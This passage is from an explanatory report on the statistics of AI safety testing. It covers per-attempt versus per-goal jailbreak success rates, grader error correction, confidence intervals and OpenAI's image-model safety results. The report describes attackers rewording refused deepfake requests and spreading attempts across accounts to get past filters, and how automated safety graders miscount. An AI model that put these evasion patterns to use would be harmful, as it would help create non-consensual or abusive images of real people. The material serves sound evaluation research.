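The per-attempt rate is the right one for casual users who make a request only once, provided the test prompts resemble their requests.

Someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate may try 20 times, rewording the request after each refusal, and needs only one success. The relevant figure is the per-goal rate at about 20 attempts, preferably from a test where the testers also reworded their requests. The formula's estimate can be far too low if a good rewording raises the chance of success, or far too high if 20 near-copies of a blocked prompt all hit the same filter.

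An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts, so the per-goal rate over a large number of attempts matters most. The developer can partly control that number. If it suspends accounts after 50 blocked requests, an attacker with one account will never reach 1,000 attempts, but an attacker with 20 accounts might.

A per-goal rate means very little unless the report states the attempt budget, the maximum number of attempts per goal. A rate of 63% could describe a product that fails on most first attempts or, with a large enough budget, one that fails once in 100 attempts. The budget can even change how attacks rank. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack with one response per goal scored 32%, and another with up to 25 scored 64%. When both had up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also reduced the second attack's number of starting points, so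 the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for a range of numbers of attempts, and comparing each attack with plain requests repeated the same number of times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, says testers should choose these numbers in advance so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. It also recommends that they report per-attempt and cumulative results, and explain what they do when an attack succeeds early.

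Whether testers stop working on a goal once they reach it can greatly change the per-attempt rate. Suppose a test has two goals, one that every attempt reaches and one that no attempt reaches, and allows 100 attempts at each. If testers make all 200 attempts, they will count 100 successes, or 50%. If they stop working on a goal once they reach it, they will count one success in 101 attempts, or about 1%. The per-goal rate is 50% in both cases.

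## Deciding which outputs count as harmful

An automated grader judged that the 27 missed images in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 broke the rules. If the grader misapplied the rules, the count could include images that didn't break them or leave out harmful images that did. The count would also leave out any harmful images that the rules allow.

### From a written policy to a yes or no

Calculating a failure rate requires turning a written policy into a yes-or-no judgement of every output. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, people rated language models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The audit counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. A response scored 3 if it gave some relevant information but with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. Raising the cut-off to 4 would reclassify those responses as harmless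 and lower the failure rates without any change in the models' behaviour.

The raters judged whether a model was willing to help, regardless of how good the help was, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. This standard suits a test of whether a model keeps refusing, but it overstates how much usable help an attacker would get.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used a grader that gave each response one of several labels, and counted every label except "safe and coherent" as a failure. Its failure rates are particularly sensitive to the boundary between "safe and coherent" and "non-refusal", so the researchers recommend extra checks of responses near that boundary.

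Definitions also change over time. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reports that it has moved from matching outputs against a list of categories to judging the real risk of harm. A bloody wound in a first-aid diagram might count as a failure under the old approach but not under the new one. Outside estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made also differ, partly because their definitions differ.

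Many graders of text check only whether the model complied, and assume that complying with any prompt on the list is harmful. If a prompt is innocent, even a good grader will wrongly label a compliant answer as harmful. In the jailbreak study with the question about dating apps, some models answered 80–94% of the plain prompts in categories such as adult content, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. The study also presented a success rate above 80% on its political prompts as a failure of OpenAI's ban on political activities, although most of those prompts were borderline. Such high success rates on plain prompts are a reason to read the prompts before concluding that the model is unsafe.

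### Who applies the policy

For the audit, the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, after a qualifying quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the 5% disagreement rate is several times the failure rates in OpenAI's image cards.

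Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most large tests label outputs with software. One option is a classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that takes text or images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm.

A language model can also judge outputs by reasoning directly from a written policy, as OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes. This should make it easier to use when the rules change. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power. The time and computing power matter less when testing 3,000 images than when filtering every image a product makes.

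### Why deepfakes are hard to label

A realistic nude image could look the same whether or not it is harmful, because the identity, consent and age of the person shown often aren't visible in it. If the person doesn't exist, some services would allow the image. If the face belongs to a classmate of whoever requested it, the image is a sexual deepfake, unless perhaps the classmate agreed to it. If the person is under 18, it may be child sexual abuse material.

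The request can supply some of the missing information, for example if it names a celebrity or includes a photo to edit. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses uploaded images together with the prompt to catch malicious edits. A grader that saw only the finished picture would miss this evidence. But a photo of a private person doesn't reveal who they are, and a user can simply claim to have their consent.

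A policy can avoid the question of consent by banning all sexual images of real people. OpenAI's image cards describe sexual deepfakes of real people as violations without mentioning an exception for consent. A ban like this makes labelling more consistent, but the failure rate then includes any images the person shown had agreed to.

Age is harder to avoid, and graders usually have to estimate it from appearance. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that people choosing a tool to detect child sexual abuse material typically can't find out how well it estimates age or how much AI-generated material it misses. Some of these tools are trained on real abuse material, while others rely on proxy signals and can miss images where the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

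Even correctly labelled deepfakes may be hard to find in the results. The Images 2.5 card puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the failure rate was 1.64% in that category and 0.52% for sexual content, but neither figure is a failure rate for sexual deepfakes.

### What a grader's mistakes do to the rate

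A grader can miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. On average,

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs (0.1%) are harmful, and the grader flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate, and 91% of the flags are false. If half of the outputs were harmful, the measured rate would be 48%, close to the true 50%. Testing a grader on an even mix of harmful and harmless examples can therefore make it look much more accurate than it will be when failures are rare.

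*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting language models that accept audio, checked its grader by having people label 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader agreed with the human raters 90.8% of the time. It flagged 98.4% of the responses they had rated unsafe, but also 13.7% of those they had rated safe, because it tended to flag harmless responses that touched on a dangerous topic. Overall, it rated 45.2% of the responses unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the human raters. With the same error rates, it would report a failure rate of about 14.5% for a product whose true rate was 1%.

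The outputs in the Coin Flip audit were harder to judge. One automated grader had flagged all 6,642 of them as harmful, but people confirmed only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs, four other graders did little better than chance. The researchers had excluded plain refusals, which are easy to label, so this result doesn't show that graders perform near chance in general. But an attack's success rate counts only flagged outputs, so it can be far off if most flags are wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. They didn't label any outputs that the first grader had passed as safe, so their correction could only lower the rates.

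OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors, but neither image card gives an error rate for the grader. In the Images 2.0 test, the grader passed 2,427 of the 3,112 images as harmless and flagged the other 685. If it wrongly flagged harmless images equal to 1% of the number it passed, about 24 of the 685 would be false violations. Good filters would let those harmless images through, and OpenAI would then count them as misses. In the worst case, 24 of the 27 misses would be grader errors. OpenAI could check this by having someone look at the 27 images, but it doesn't report having done so.

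### Correcting the rate

If a tester knows the grader's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example above, it turns the measured 1.094% back into 0.1%.

But the tester has to know the FPR very precisely. With an assumed FPR of 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about double the true rate. With 1.1%, it is slightly below zero. The TPR matters much less. Assuming 85% instead of 95% raises the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.11%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its own method, in which most of the bias comes from mistakes about the FPR when failures are rare.

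Estimating a false positive rate of about 1% to within ±0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 harmless outputs labelled by people. Evaluators with that many human labels could instead count the failures in a random sample of 38,000 outputs. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the estimate from that count would be about three times as precise as the corrected rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation. The interval covers uncertainty about the grader's error rates as well as variation in the test results. The error rates are estimated from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. In a simulation with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, the corrected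 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled out.

The intervals can be wide. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, which is still too wide to tell a 1% failure rate from 2%. They also worked out when it is better to ignore the grader and label the same number of randomly chosen outputs by hand. By their formula, if the true rate is below about 1%, using the grader makes the estimate less precise even when it is right about 99% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones.

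Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label differently. Suppose a grader flags 5% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 500 from the full 10,000 and find 15 harmful (3%), while the grader flags 30 of the same 500 (6%). The grader overcounts by three percentage points in the sample, so the corrected rate for the full set is 5% minus 3 points, or 2%. This is lower than the 3% from the human labels alone because the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set. PPI++, an improved version, gives the grader's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

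*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Human labels covered 10% of the votes, or between 41 and 49 in each comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, against 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from the human labels alone, so these weak graders seem to have saved no human work.

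How much human labeling an automated grader can replace depends on how closely its labels track the human ones and on how common failures are. For a grader that flags 95% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, a formula in Shen and colleagues' paper implies that unlimited automated labels would cut the number of human labels needed by 88% if half of the outputs were harmful, but by only 8% if 0.1% were.

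Newer methods reduce the cost further, but the published gains are modest or come from tests where the harm was common:

- Shen and colleagues use the human labels to limit how good or bad the grader could plausibly be. On data about unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the average squared error by about 9%, and by more than 30% when they also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence and had few human labels.
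- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose intervals stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It needed 616 human labels, against 742 for the best alternative, to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines to within a ten-point interval. The true share was 55%.
- *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the rate. If a product must fail less than 1% of the time, and the grader has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the measured rate has to be below 1.94%. The tester must still allow for uncertainty about those error rates.

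When failures are rare, having people check every flagged output may be more practical. In the earlier example, they would check 1,094 outputs instead of 100,000. If they made no mistakes, they would remove all 999 false flags, leaving a measured rate of 0.095%. The tester would also need to label a sample of the unflagged outputs to look for harm the grader missed.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the reviewers can't tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old either, the corrected rate will include their mistakes.

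### Why the same grader can be unfair

A grader's errors would matter less for comparisons if they affected every product equally, but they often don't. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both really fail 50% of the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each, but makes different kinds of mistakes. Their figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
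|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful outputs flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless outputs flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Grader accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the grader is quicker to flag its outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two graders frequently mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks can cause the same problem, because some confuse a model into producing nonsense, which graders may count as a successful attack.

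This is also a risk for corrected rates. Reusing one calibration set for several models saves human labels. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen allows this even if the models fail at different rates, whereas prediction-powered inference doesn't. But the grader's TPR and FPR have to be the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checked this using two models' answers to exam questions. For one grader on biology, TPR minus FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. (A grader that flagged outputs at random would score zero.) Sharing the calibration there could produce a confident result that favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison.

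### Asking the grader ten times

Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, helps with random mistakes. Suppose a grader recognises a certain harmful image 80% of the time, and each judgement is independent. The grader will flag the image about 97% of the time if consensus means at least six of the ten judgements, but only about 11% of the time if all ten must agree. OpenAI doesn't specify which rule it used.

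Grading an output repeatedly doesn't correct errors that the grader makes every time. If the grader consistently mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, all ten gradings will be wrong, and their agreement will make the verdict look very reliable.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this with a standard formula:

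effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of graders and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. For nine language models, ρ was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The task involved recognising contradictions rather than harm, but in the Coin Flip audit, too, safety graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

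*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten models is worth 3.5 independent votes, and finds that the models still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Ten judgements by a single model probably share even more errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.8, the ten judgements would be worth only 1.2 independent votes.

The grader may also make the same mistakes as the filters it is used to test. If both fail to recognize that a realistic deepfake shows a real private person, the filters let it through and OpenAI counts it as a safe output. To find these errors, someone with access to the prompts and any uploaded photos would have to label a sample of the 2,427 images that the grader passed as harmless. Checking the 27 missed images wouldn't reveal them.

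## Confidence intervals and what zero failures show

OpenAI's count of 27 missed images would be uncertain even if the grader had made no mistakes. With another 3,112 prompts of the same kind, the count might have been 22 or 33. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that allows for this chance variation. If the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true rate.

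Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI developers to publish confidence intervals, at a time when most reported only scores, with the best in bold. Miller treats the prompts in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and the interval applies to that population. A tester can also ask how much the result would change if the same prompts were run again. The interval is then usually narrower, but it applies only to those prompts.

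### Three ways to compute an interval

If the prompts are independent draws and each runs once, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a heavily weighted coin. The textbook interval approximates this distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For a measured rate p̂ from n prompts, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For 27 failures in 3,112 it is 0.17 percentage points, which gives an interval from 0.54% to 1.19%.

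The normal interval has two weaknesses when failures are few. It is symmetric, although the true rate can be further above a low measured rate than below it. Its width also depends on the measured rate, so a test that happens to find few failures gets a narrow interval. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the formula implies perfect certainty. With one, two or three failures, the interval extends below 0%.

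The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by working backwards. For every possible true rate p, it asks whether the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself would produce. It keeps every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

Solving this quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the true failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 27 or more failures, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 27 or fewer.

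| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 failures in 3,112 | 0.54% to 1.19% | 0.60% to 1.26% | 0.57% to 1.26% |
| 1 failure in 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 3.62% |

With 27 failures, the choice of confidence interval method hardly matters. The true rate for prompts like OpenAI's could plausibly be a third lower than the measured 0.87%, or nearly 50% higher.

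Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated results. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve for large samples. They drew true success rates uniformly from 0% to 100% and simulated tests of up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests.

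The normal interval's coverage error is also larger when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 prompts will have no failures, and the normal interval will have zero width. So overall, a 95% normal interval contains the true rate about 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval over the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. They are equally happy with a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For OpenAI's 27 failures, this also gives 0.60% to 1.26%. The exact interval still has an advantage for safety claims because, if the trials are independent, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval does so only on average.

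A large test doesn't remove the problem if the developer also reports results by category. Bowyer and colleagues point out that each part of a benchmark needs its own interval, and the parts can be very small.

### What zero failures rule out

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

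(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The resulting limit of 3/n is called the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of tests of this size would find at least one failure. The rule gives only an upper limit, since a rate can't be below zero. The exact interval in the table above allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is closer to 3.7/n.

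Zero failures in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one failure in 174. That is useful to know, but it is a long way from zero. Kaur also calculated how often a clean result would occur at various true rates:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
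| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A product that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 more often than not, while one that fails once in 100 almost never would. Passing all 520 is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate. Ruling out rates much lower than 1% takes far more prompts than most tests have.

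Kaur puts this in terms of how far a result should shift someone's belief between two rates. Zero failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A single failure in 520 prompts proves that the harm is possible, but it still favours 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would typically produce five failures.

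In its Images 2.5 results, OpenAI reports that 0.00% of prompts in the extremism category led to an unsafe image with either new model, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but the number is probably 39, because 2.56% is one in 39 and every other percentage in the category is also a whole number of thirty-ninths. A multiple such as 78 would also fit.

If the test used 39 prompts and the model failed none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.4% at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives 7.7% because it is less accurate for small tests. With 78 prompts, the limit is 3.8%. A model that failed on 5% of such prompts would still have about a 14% chance of passing all 39. If there were 39 prompts, the fall from 2.56% to 0.00% would be a difference of one prompt, and reporting it to two decimal places makes it look much more precise than it is.

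### The Images 2.5 results in full

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and followed it with Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*. The September test compared two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and the faster GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with Images 2.0. These are the shares of prompts that led to an unsafe image the user would have seen:

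| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
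| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst has a lower rate than Images 2.0 in seven of the nine categories, the same rate for hate and a higher one for wrongdoing. Neither these differences nor the overall difference is statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if two equally safe models would differ by at least that much less than 5% of the time by chance.

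The way the products avoided harm did change significantly. The share of prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share that ended in a block fell from 23.1% to 21.9% with Sunburst and 19.2% with Flare. It is unclear whether users would also have seen fewer unsafe images.

OpenAI checked significance with an exact McNemar test, which is designed for two models that have run the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts where one model failed and the other didn't. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these prompts.

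Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 10. If the new model's ten failures are all among the old model's 20, the models differ on ten prompts, and the new one did better on all of them. Ten fair coin tosses all land the same way about 0.2% of the time, so the improvement is significant. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, they differ on 30, split 20 to 10. Thirty tosses split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time, so the improvement isn't significant. The failure rates are 2% and 1% in both cases, so a reader who has only the two rates can't carry out the test.

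Miller recommends paired comparisons, which compare two models question by question. If the models tend to do poorly on the same questions, this removes much of the chance variation without extra testing.

Pairing the results by prompt seems to have helped OpenAI only a little. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of prompts, but the overall percentages fit 34 failures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0 in about 3,112 prompts, the size of the April test. If those counts are right, Sunburst and Images 2.0 failed mostly on different prompts, because ten or more shared failures would have made Sunburst's improvement significant. A 95% interval that ignores the pairing puts the change in failure rate between a fall of 1.12 percentage points and a rise of 0.03. Sunburst might therefore fail less than half as often as Images 2.0 on prompts like these, or it might be no better.

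Based on the inferred counts, Images 2.0 had 27 failures in April and apparently 51 in September. If the prompts and grading had been equivalent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so something about the test or the product probably changed.

The smaller categories had too few failures for the comparison to reach statistical significance. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst. Even a model with no failures would have differed from Images 2.0 on only four prompts, and four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The test needs at least six prompts that all favour one model. The drop from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst may be a large improvement, but the test was too small to show it.

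### Sixty comparisons at once

OpenAI compared each of two new models with the old one on three outcomes, for all prompts together and in each of nine categories. It marked 12 of these 60 comparisons as significant. If the models did not differ, a 5% threshold would still produce up to three significant results on average. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 64%.

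The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.08% for 60 comparisons. OpenAI says it made no such adjustment. It also doesn't publish the probabilities behind its asterisks, so a reader can't tell which of the 12 marked results would still be significant after the correction. Twelve is well above the three expected by chance, but the results come in pairs, because a rise in safe pictures accompanies each fall in blocks.

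Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't change the finding on unsafe images. The correction would make the significance threshold stricter, and none of those 20 comparisons was significant even at 5%.

### How many prompts it takes to see an improvement

A test's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two models tested on separate, independent prompts, the number each needs is approximately

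n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which would also detect a change for the worse.

Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. Most public benchmarks are much too small for this. In Kaur's simulations of eight of them, the chance of detecting the fall ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a 23% chance. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the benchmarks had at least an 80% chance of detecting a halving, because a test records more failures when they are common.

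The same formula suggests that OpenAI would have needed around 7,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. Pairing results by prompt could reduce that number if the models failed on many of the same prompts. With about 3,100 prompts, the test could probably have detected a halving of the failure rate but was likely to miss a fall of a third. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe, or that safety has not worsened on wrongdoing prompts, where Sunburst's rate was higher.

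Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. With 299 prompts and no failures, a tester can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that one model fails half as often as another takes more than ten times as many prompts for each model.

### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. The Images 2.0 test in thinking mode clearly broke this assumption, because OpenAI ran each prompt about 2.2 times on average. A prompt that produced a harmful image the first time was probably more likely than average to do so again.

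Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in each cluster, or group of related trials, and ρ is now the correlation between the results of two trials in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information.

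For thinking mode, m is about 2.23. If ρ is 0, so that a prompt's first result doesn't help to predict its second, the effective sample size is the full 6,944. If ρ is 1, so that each prompt either always or never fails, the repeats add no information and the effective sample size is 3,112. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 4,300. OpenAI could calculate ρ from its own data but doesn't report it.

For the 0.84% failure rate in thinking mode, the Wilson interval is 0.65% to 1.08% if the attempts were independent, and about 0.57% to 1.22% if the repeats added no information. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula gives only a rough approximation. A more careful analysis would use a model that allows the failure rate to vary between prompts.

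The repeats were enough to measure the filters' miss rate. The Wilson interval for that rate is 2.7% to 5.7% in standard mode and 9.8% to 15.8% in thinking mode. If the 464 violating images from thinking mode carried only as much information as 232 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 9% to 17%, still well above the one for standard mode. The filters therefore missed a larger share of the violating images from thinking mode, whatever the reason.

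Miller explains that repeating prompts has limited value for estimating a failure rate. Repeats reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness on each prompt, but not the uncertainty that comes from the tester's choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, and no number of repeats would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers as if each came from a new question.

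### Many versions of one prompt

Prompts can be related even if each runs only once. Testers often write a few templates and use a language model to produce variations, and a filter that catches one variation may well catch the rest. With ten variations per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. If OpenAI's 3,112 prompts had this structure, the interval for standard mode would widen from 0.60–1.26% to about 0.52–1.45%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many templates or ideas its prompts came from.

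The loss can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it by drawing many sets of 100 maths problems from the same pool and scoring a small language model on each. When the problems came from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variations each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, but they contained the model's score on the full pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

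Maths templates are an extreme case, with a ρ of about 0.74. Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. The ρ for red-team prompts could fall between these figures or outside them, and it probably differs between attacks.

Testers can account for clusters after running a test. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how similar results are within each cluster. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple formula. The questions therefore carried only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would have.

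This correction needs many clusters, though. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable in small tests, while the simple and clustered formulas were not. In Qiu's experiment, intervals from a related method that resamples whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

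Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other templates and widens the interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to 93–98% for average scores, but coverage was only 76% with ten templates for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. That measure has the same form as a per-goal rate, so intervals for per-goal rates on clustered prompts may need particular care.

Clusters also make zero failures weaker evidence, because they make it more likely that every trial passes. Suppose the 39 extremism prompts were 13 ideas, each worded in three ways, and the wording made no difference. Zero failures in 39 trials would then be equivalent to zero in 13, and the upper limit on the true failure rate would rise from 7.4% to about 21%.

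### Errors that no interval includes

More prompts make an interval narrower, but they don't correct a mistake that affects every trial. In the earlier example of a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the true failure rate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 1.09%. With 100,000 outputs, the 95% interval around the measured rate is 1.03% to 1.16%, and even its lower end is about ten times the true rate. Only an interval for a corrected rate accounts for the grader's errors.

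Biased prompts have the same effect. If the testers wrote only in English, or left out an attack that works half the time, the interval describes only how the product handles the prompts they wrote. OpenAI similarly warns that its Images 2.5 results apply to a fixed test set and to the particular models and safeguards it tested.

Kaur describes an extreme case in which a test with no failures is misleading. Suppose a product fails on just one kind of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up most real requests. The test could easily find no failures in 520 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 0.57%, while the product failed on most real requests. Nobody expects a gap that large, but the statistics alone can't rule it out. To apply the limit to real use, someone has to show that the test prompts resemble real ones.

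## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

If a product fails once in a million requests, a test of 3,112 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of finding a failure, even if the prompts closely resemble real requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day would still produce about 1,000 failures daily. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million.

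Kaur calculates how little we can learn about failures this rare from a smaller test in which none occur. Other researchers try to estimate the rate without counting failures.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur compares two candidate failure rates, a higher one that would be unacceptable and a lower one that would be acceptable. Someone who thinks they are equally likely starts with even odds. If n independent prompts produce no failures, then

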